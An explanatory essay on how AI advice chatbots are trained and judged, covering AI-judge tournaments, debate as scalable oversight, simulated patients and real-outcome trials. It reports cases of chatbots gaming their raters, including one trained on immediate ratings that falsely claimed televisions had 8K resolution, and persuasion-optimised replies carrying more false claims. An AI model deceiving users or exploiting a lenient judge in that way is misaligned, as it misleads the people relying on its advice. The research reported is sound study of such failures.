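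A language model can write far too many answers to list, so it writes a few per question and a small preference model estimates their win rates. Wu and colleagues used 60,000 questions and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 38.8% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The training raised its win rate by more than 11 percentage points and required no new human ratings.

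However, AlpacaEval also relies on an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from one automatic judge to score well with another, which is evidence that the two judges share some standards. More contests between the same players can't show whether those standards are good.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, a system for proposing scientific hypotheses, runs a more elaborate contest. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents, each a copy of Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. A scientist states a research goal, and the agents then repeat this cycle:

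- The generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its techniques is to simulate a debate among experts and write down the hypothesis that emerges.
- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would. It searches for earlier work, splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament. A new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Leading hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, while weaker ones get a single quick comparison.
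- The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. It never overwrites the originals, so a revision that makes a hypothesis worse should lose to it in the tournament.
- The meta-review agent summarises faults that keep coming up and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions.

Like AlphaGo Zero's search, the tournament concentrates on the most promising candidates. But the agents' underlying network does not learn from the results. All the improvement comes from the text that the agents pass to one another.

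The ratings work as they do for Go programs, except that a win means only that Gemini preferred the hypothesis.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses kept rising as it used more computation, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses were eventually rated above the experts' own best guesses. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are automatic and are not checked against an independent ground truth. The ratings could have risen because the hypotheses improved or because they became more convincing to Gemini.

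### How far outside checks support the ratings

The researchers ran several checks to find out which. The largest used GPQA diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of the questions. So the tournament's ratings do help identify correct answers, at least where a question has one correct option.

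The evidence is much thinner for open questions. Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ordering would give every system an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, a system ranked at random would average 2.36 or better more than a third of the time. The researchers say they need larger studies to draw reliable conclusions.

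Laboratory tests give results that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked suggestions for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. In a further test of three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, one inhibited the cells. For liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

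Six successes out of eleven is encouraging, but every candidate had a high rating and an expert's approval. The tests don't show how much the tournament contributed, because there are no results for low-rated candidates or for drugs the oncologists would have chosen on their own. The tests also used cells, and many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

A scientist can at least run such a test within weeks. For the person with the bad knee, a tournament would produce a top-rated reply, but no experiment would follow to test it.

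### Debate and what the judge doesn't know

Co-Scientist's debates draw on an older proposal for helping a judge who knows less than the systems being judged. In that proposal, two models argue for opposite answers, and each strengthens its case by exposing the other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do in court.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the arguments but not the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. Without the debate or the story, humans were correct 60% of the time and AI judges 48%.

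Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including maths and programming, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Their judges were all language models weaker than the debaters. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for whichever answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong. A fairer test of debate's value compares it with letting the judge answer alone. Debate won that comparison when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

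This is probably because a genuine quotation gives the judge a new fact it can trust. If one debater leaves out a passage that hurts its case, the other has an incentive to quote it. When the debaters have no extra information, they can offer only arguments, and a judge that couldn't solve the problem itself may not be able to tell which argument is sound.

Some disputes about the knee would suit a debate. If the medical records show that the joint has locked twice, a debater could quote the entry, and a judge who had overlooked it would change its verdict. But no entry in the records can settle whether another year of pain is worse than the risk of surgery. Each side can make a good case, and the judge's choice would reflect its own values or which side wrote better.

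Experiments with Co-Scientist also suggest that outside information matters. Without a search tool, its reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty. With search, the average fell to 2.38, a much more accurate score. Comparing hypotheses through debate made the rankings of strong ones more accurate and less dependent on which came first in the prompt, but debate alone could not have shown the agent that an idea was already published.

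*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses Elo ratings to compare debating strategies. One kind of rating measures how often a strategy persuades the judge, and the other measures how well a pair of strategies finds correct answers. The second requires questions with known answers, so a contest over advice can normally produce only the persuasion rating.

### Getting more out of the same judge

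Much of the error in a judge's verdicts is random, and developers can reduce it. An ordinary AI judge gives whole-number scores, so replies often tie. Suppose a judge using a five-point scale gives one reply a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5. If it reports only the most likely score, both replies get a 4. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.45 and 4.20, so the first reply ranks higher.

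*LLM-as-a-Verifier* builds on this idea. The researchers measured how often a judge gave a successful attempt at a computing task a higher score than a failed one:

| Change to the judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale, from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average of 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

In one difficult case, a judge scoring in whole numbers gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials and chose the better one in the other 12. With averaged scores on the 20-level scale, it chose correctly in 77 trials and wrongly in 23. The finer scale showed that the judge did tend to score the better attempt higher, but it also turned some harmless ties into wrong verdicts.

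The researchers also reduced the number of comparisons a tournament needs. Judging every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Their method first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first position and once in second. It then compares every candidate only with the few that did best. With three leaders, the whole method takes 74 comparisons.

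Choosing among five attempts in this way raised the success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible improvement. On MedAgentBench, which tests models on tasks in simulated medical records, success rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. These gains are useful, but retrieving the right entry from a patient's record has a result that can be checked, unlike advising the patient what to do about it.

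Repeated evaluation also can't remove a bias that the judge shows every time. It reduces only random error, so when the bias favors the worse reply by more than the true difference in quality, averaging more comparisons makes the judge more likely to choose that reply. Suppose the reply with the locking warning is 2 points better, but the judge overrates the smoother reply that omits the warning by 3 points. If random error in the difference has a standard deviation of 6 points, a single comparison picks the better reply 43% of the time. Averaging 16 independent comparisons lowers that to 25%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 5%.

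### Judges that prefer the machine's version

Recent experiments suggest that AI judges share a strong bias towards text written by AI. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. The judge then compared the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on the combination, the judge preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judge used a rubric written by GPT-5.6, the AI version scored higher every time.

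This is partly because the rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that repeated material from the whole paper scored better than one whose human author had deliberately left it out. Training on medical rubrics similarly encouraged padding.

Li and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, expect the published section to be better. This is reasonable for carefully selected papers, but some of the replacements may really have been improvements. *LitReview Arena* (2026) is a more direct test because experts also judged the texts. The experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, a gap so large that a human review would almost never win. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts about which reviews covered the expected papers, so its problem was mainly in judging how the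 reviews used those papers.

Scoring each answer separately doesn't avoid the problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automatic scores for research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings, and none of the scoring methods closely matched the experts. The AI judges gave almost every idea a similar, fairly good score. A contest at least forces a judge to choose, but the judge can be confident and wrong, as the literature reviews show.

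Some results are better. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), an AI judge of likely scientific impact agreed with human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons (77%). That judge was specialised in predicting how often papers get cited, and the sample was small, with only two annotators. Still, the bias probably varies a lot with the judge and the task.

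Li and colleagues also reduced it by having a model rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert sections scored higher than the AI ones. On papers not used in this process, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the AI's favour to 2.8 in the experts' favour. The new rubrics rewarded selectivity and concision over coverage. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the same model without that training 16 to 2 in a blind comparison by the researchers, who judged sections of their own papers.

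Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), an account of the work's first release in September, notes that only 38 human judgments support the repair, including 20 on story writing. All compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with the experts. The repair also needs expert writing known to be better than the model's. Published papers and prize-winning novels may provide that, but doctors' replies to patients are a less obvious choice because physicians seem to score below current models on HealthBench Professional.

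### What a contest adds when the referee can be wrong

A contest helps a developer use a judge's opinion efficiently. The judge chooses between evenly matched candidates instead of giving each a vague score, and saves careful comparisons for the strongest. If the judge is right more often than not about the differences that matter, a tournament can combine many weak verdicts into a fairly reliable ranking. A contest adds knowledge only when a participant brings in something the judge can check, such as a quotation, a search result or a laboratory test.

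Rating chatbots by contests between versions can also hide a lack of progress. Suppose each new version wins 60% of its contests with the version before, which is worth about 70 Elo points. After ten rounds the rating has risen by 700 points, which predicts that the latest version would beat the first 98% of the time. The rating would rise by the same amount whether the replies had become more accurate or only more agreeable to the judge. KataGo's ratings rose through millions of games while its blind spot remained, even though its referee never made a mistake.

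Developers can check whether the ratings still track good advice by entering replies whose ranking they already know. A doctor could take good replies about knees, delete the most important warning from each and polish the rest. If the damaged versions start to beat the originals as training goes on, the ratings no longer track good advice. The test catches only the kinds of damage the doctor thought to include, but it is easy enough to repeat at every round.

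## Can simulated patients and clients replace the game board?

When an AI judge compares two replies about the knee, it has no data on what the person does after reading either one. AlphaGo Zero can look ahead because the rules of Go determine the exact position after every move it considers. A chatbot could look ahead with a simulated user, a language model that plays the patient, client or advice-seeker and answers each of the chatbot's replies. A program could then continue the conversation for several turns and compare where different replies lead.

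To replace the board, a simulator has to supply:

- how the person replies, including whether they understood;
- what they hold back, such as a job on a building site that they don't think is relevant;
- what they do next, which might be to book the operation, or to do the exercises for two weeks and give up;
- how it turns out, which here means the state of the knee a year later.

Language models can learn what patients and clients say and leave out from a great deal of human conversation. There is less data on what people do next, because that mostly happens after the transcript ends. When a model simulates the consequences of advice, such as the state of a patient's knee, it can write a convincing account of a recovery that would never have happened.

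### Google's doctor and its imaginary patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, describe the first version. They had transcripts of nearly 99,000 real consultations, but these missed many conditions and were full of interruptions and slang. So they also had AMIE generate consultations of its own:

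1. For a given disease, a program collects web passages on who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment. AMIE turns them into a case description that includes the diagnosis.
2. One copy of AMIE plays the patient. Another plays the doctor, without seeing the case description. A third decides when the conversation is over.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, receives the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's questions, manner and accuracy.
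4. The doctor starts again with the same patient, with the comments and the earlier conversation in view. After two such revisions, the dialogue joins the training data.

The researchers trained AMIE on these dialogues, and the new version then played every part in the next round. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions.

Tu and colleagues call this self-play, but the patient and doctor aren't competing and neither can win, so the improvement has to come from the critic. The critic can steer the doctor's questions because it is given the diagnosis. It relies only on its instructions for everything else, such as manner, and the researchers concede that their ability to describe a good consultation limited the gains. AMIE, which also served as the rater, rated the revised dialogues better than the originals more often than not. Its ratings had agreed with specialists'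 about as well as specialists agreed with one another.

The simulated patients were also unusually cooperative. They were instructed to answer honestly, whereas a real patient might play down how much they drink. The researchers also acknowledge that the simulated patients didn't cover the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations.

### AMIE against doctors

In the main test, actors played the patients in 149 scenarios. Each patient consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order, and the actors did not know which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. AMIE's ranked lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or all ten.

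Tu and colleagues then had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. By an automatic score, these were about as accurate as the diagnoses from its own conversations, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians' diagnoses. AMIE was therefore better than the physicians at interpreting what patients said, but it only matched them at interviewing, the skill that a simulated patient trains most directly.

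The text chat probably held the physicians back. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot study with actors and automatic marking, in which physicians scored 57.5% for history-taking by text and 77.5% by voice. AMIE scored 78.3% both ways, so the physicians nearly matched it when they could talk. AMIE still led in reasoning and diagnosis by video, with 97.5% against 76.2%. The margins of error are often ten points or more either way.

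*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) moved testing of AMIE from actors to real patients at a Boston clinic. A hundred adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to. Eight weeks after the appointments, a panel read the records of the 98 patients who attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first suggestion matched the panel's diagnosis in 56% of cases, one of its top three in 75% and one of its top seven in 90%.

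Physicians who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison is rough because the staff met the patients and also received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses. That list may also have influenced the final diagnosis in some cases. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients, though their cases may simply have been easier.

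The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, and the researchers checked diagnoses but not recoveries. Finding out whether AMIE makes patients healthier would take a different kind of trial.

The Boston version of AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, without medical fine-tuning. Its developers used simulated patients only to refine its instructions. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the value of the original self-play training. A stronger general model may have made that training unnecessary.

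### Microsoft's cases with known answers

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes a simulator built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals findings only on request. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The simulator also adds up costs, at $300 per visit plus American prices for the tests.

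No published case includes the result of every test that someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a result was missing, but this reply revealed which tests did not lead toward the diagnosis, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found possible problems with eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

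Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for consistency. The panel looks for questions whose answers could change the diagnosis at little expense. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that a patient's knee has torn cartilage and a 70% chance that it has arthritis. If the joint locks in half of torn knees and a tenth of arthritic ones, learning that this knee locks raises the chance of a tear to 68%, and learning that it doesn't lowers the chance to 19%, without a scan.

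In one of the journal's cases, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
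|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a strong model, the panel mainly saved money. The improvement from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, but the fall in cost was.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the published cases are online. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304. However, the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

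This benchmark has something close to a win condition, because each case had a diagnosis before the questioning began. A program can replay a case a thousand times, ask its questions in a different order each time and check every result. The check is an AI judge's opinion, but the judge is given the correct diagnosis, and its verdicts differed from the physicians' on only five of 112 diagnoses.

Treatment advice has no hidden answer of this kind. Even if a chatbot correctly established that the knee has arthritis, the person would still have to decide whether to have the operation. A case file covers only the treatment the patient had, so a Gatekeeper would have to guess the result of the alternative, which the person wants to know.

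### Scoring a reply by what follows

Most preference training rewards each reply on its own, which favours answering at once even when a question would help more. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by the conversations it leads to. A simulated user with a goal of its own answers the reply, the chatbot responds, and the two continue for a few turns. The program samples several such futures and gives the reply the score

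average over futures of [task score + judge's score − min(λ · tokens, 1)]

The task score compares the end result with a reference solution. The judge's score, from 0 to 1, measures how engaging the conversation was. The last term is a length penalty weighted by λ.

Suppose one reply about the knee recommends exercise straight away, and its three sampled futures score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. Another reply only asks what work the person does. A rater who saw only that reply would mark it down because it contains no advice. But in two of its three sampled futures, the person mentions the building site and the advice changes. The three futures score 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7, an average of 1.0, so training favours the question.

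The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it with 201 people who were writing documents such as blog posts. Compared with the untrained model, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some of the writers also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

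These results show that practice with simulated users can help real users. But the training tasks were document editing, programming and maths, where the task score could be based on a reference solution, which the knee question doesn't have.

CollabLLM uses simulated futures only in training. A chatbot could also use tree search to plan during the conversation, as AlphaGo Zero does during a game. The branches would alternate between replies the chatbot might give and what the person might say next. The search would work as in Go, except that a simulated user would supply the person's answers and the value estimate would predict how well the conversation will end. Unlike CollabLLM's method, it would devote more of its samples to promising replies.

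Conversation is much harder to search than Go. The same reply can get many different answers, so each branch needs several samples before its average is reliable. A Go simulation runs the network once, but generating a 300-token exchange runs a language model 300 times, so choosing one reply with 1,600 simulated exchanges would take 480,000 tokens. A planner could reduce the computation by searching over types of move, such as "ask about work" or "explain the risk of infection", and writing out only the one it picks.

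Errors in the simulator also build up with each exchange, so a deeper search would rely more on unrealistic conversations. If each simulated answer has a 90% chance of being one that the real person might give, only 59% of conversations remain realistic after five exchanges.

### Ratings after simulated consequences

One remedy for ratings that come too early is to show the rater a simulated outcome first, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *RLHS*. In their main experiment, a chatbot had the full details of three products, and a simulated customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, had to ask about them. The customer then bought a product or left, and rated the service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the need before rating the service.

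When the ratings came straight after the chat, training raised the customers' satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose questions from a short menu, and the chatbot's replies were prepared in advance. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the need and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

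| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people could barely tell the two models apart, so ratings collected then would not have shown the large difference in how well the advice served them.

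Hindsight works here because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Saying that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change the television in the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, since the chatbot's words can't influence those mistakes.

A mistaken simulator can still train a chatbot to give bad advice. Suppose that exercise would help 65% of people with this knee problem and the operation would help 55%, but the simulator predicts that the operation would help 80%. A chatbot trained on those simulated outcomes would learn to recommend the operation, even with no incentive to deceive anyone. In the shopping experiment, the simulator could check a table to see whether a television met the customer's need, but there is no such table for knee treatments. Hindsight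 simulation therefore removes a motive for misleading people but doesn't add any knowledge of which treatment works.

### When real people take the simulated users' place

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, compared simulated users directly with real ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

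The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. Even when a chatbot did mention one, many people didn't include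 it in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The simulated users were too competent, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. When their score for choosing the right action was ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people's score was only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The simulated users were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

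Some of this may be out of date, since the chatbots were 2024 models. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the fear or symptoms of someone who is ill. AMIE did much better with real patients in Boston, perhaps because it led the interview and kept asking questions until it had a full picture. But Brodeur and colleagues measured whether AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and a physician made the decisions, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded by themselves, which is closer to the position of the person with the bad knee.

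### Training on a patient who is too easy

A chatbot that practises on simulated users like these will learn to advise someone who reports every symptom and recognises the right answer in a list. It is unlikely to learn to ask about the building site if the simulated patient always mentions it. Longer training may make this worse because the chatbot will also learn habits that work only on that simulator, just as models trained with a lenient judge learned to produce output that judge would accept.

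The Oxford results don't prove that such training fails. The study compared scenarios, whereas training depends on the simulator correctly ranking different replies to the same person. A simulator could misjudge which illnesses confuse people and still respond better to a clear question than to a vague one. CollabLLM and the hindsight-trained shopping model both improved with simulated users and then did better with real ones. In those tasks, however, people could see whether a document read well, or find out within minutes whether they had bought the right television.

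Developers could make the simulated patients more realistic by instructing some of them to forget details, misunderstand advice or stop reading early. They could use transcripts of real conversations to find out how often each of these happens. Developers would still need to test the trained chatbot on people, but this can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. At that rate, hiring people to play the patients in all 11,686 dialogues of one AMIE training round would cost roughly £14,000. The people hired could show where the chatbot's questions fail and which warnings people miss, but they couldn't report whether the operation had worked, because none of them would have the knee problem.

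## Can following up real outcomes supply the signal?

Outcome follow-up means measuring what happened to real people after they received advice. Because it doesn't rely on opinions of the advice, it is closer than any other substitute signal to the final score in a Go game. Its usefulness depends heavily on how long the outcome takes to measure, which ranges from minutes for a change of opinion to a year or more for a knee problem.

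### Minutes: changing someone's mind

Persuasion is one of the easiest results of a conversation to measure. Researchers ask how strongly a person agrees with a statement, have them chat with a model that argues for it, and then ask again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

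Part of the study used best-of-N sampling with a reward model that had learned from outcomes. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, this reward model picked one of 12 or 20 candidate replies.

With openly available models, this selection moved opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. It raised the shift from the smaller of the two models, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. With commercial models, selection added 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.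 Ahmed and Elafifi had found the same consistency in much smaller models.

The selection also made the openly available models less accurate, lowering the share of their checkable claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. People changed their minds more when a model gave them more facts, so the reward model gave higher scores to replies with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Still, the signal was based on changes of opinion, so it did not penalise a false claim that came along with a persuasive one.

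The 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In one test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.

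Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. For the contests over opinions, the researchers had told the AI to supply facts and evidence, the strategy that worked best of the eight tested in the 2025 experiments. Measured outcomes had therefore helped them choose how the AI argued, even without further training.

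So conversation can be optimised, even though it is open-ended, when results arrive within minutes and researchers can collect tens of thousands of them. Researchers can learn from these results which replies work, and an AI system can then outperform human experts.

Persuading people is different from advising them well, because a persuader starts with the conclusion. In these experiments, the researchers assigned the conclusion, and the model succeeded if the person moved towards it. One chatbot could argue for the knee operation and another against it, and both could score highly with similar patients. Listeners didn't reliably notice false claims either. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

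The immediate measurement is also a poor guide to what lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A reward model trained on the immediate measurement would mostly learn to predict changes of mind that fade.

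### Weeks: whether people follow advice and feel better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised study of personal advice that waited longer before following up. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group of about a ninth of the total talked about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

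Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised this figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the hobby group, whose chatbot had not been instructed to give advice, 59.5% said they had followed its advice. Even when an AI judge had classed the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of people followed it.

Following the advice brought no measurable lasting benefit. Discussing a problem lowered people's well-being for a while, and at the follow-up their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted about hobbies. This doesn't prove the advice was poor. One short conversation may be too little to change a person's general well-being, and someone whose knee improves may still rate their life as a whole the same. Everyone in the study also talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from the comparison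 whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped.

The results do show how much depends on which outcome a developer rewards. A chatbot rewarded for users' mood at the end of the conversation could learn to steer people from their problems to their hobbies. One rewarded when people follow its advice could learn to give whatever advice they find easiest to accept. Whether people follow advice does tell us something about its quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But well-justified advice can still be wrong for the person.

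### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients

Medicine offers more concrete outcomes, and some of the best evidence on them comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

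*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These figures are based on physicians' judgments of the notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance (kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). An AI judge, GPT-4.1, estimated that treatment errors fell by 21.5%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees took part.

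The patients' own reports were less clear. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 61% of patients did not answer the call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), reports a randomised trial in the same network that was designed to measure outcomes properly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and lost fewer than 1% of them to follow-up. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

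The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics and officers. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. This means the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, though it may have prevented none.

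The experts' ratings, by contrast, clearly improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the results for diagnoses and notes were similar. A developer with only these ratings would have concluded that the tool was a success.

The gap has several possible explanations, which the trial can't separate. Only about 2% of the control group's treatments failed, so even a perfect tool could have prevented only about two failures per 100 patients. Officers also fully followed just 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel examined, although the panel judged more than 90% of the alerts to be safe and appropriate. Finally, the tool had helped to improve the notes that the panel read, possibly without improving the care itself.

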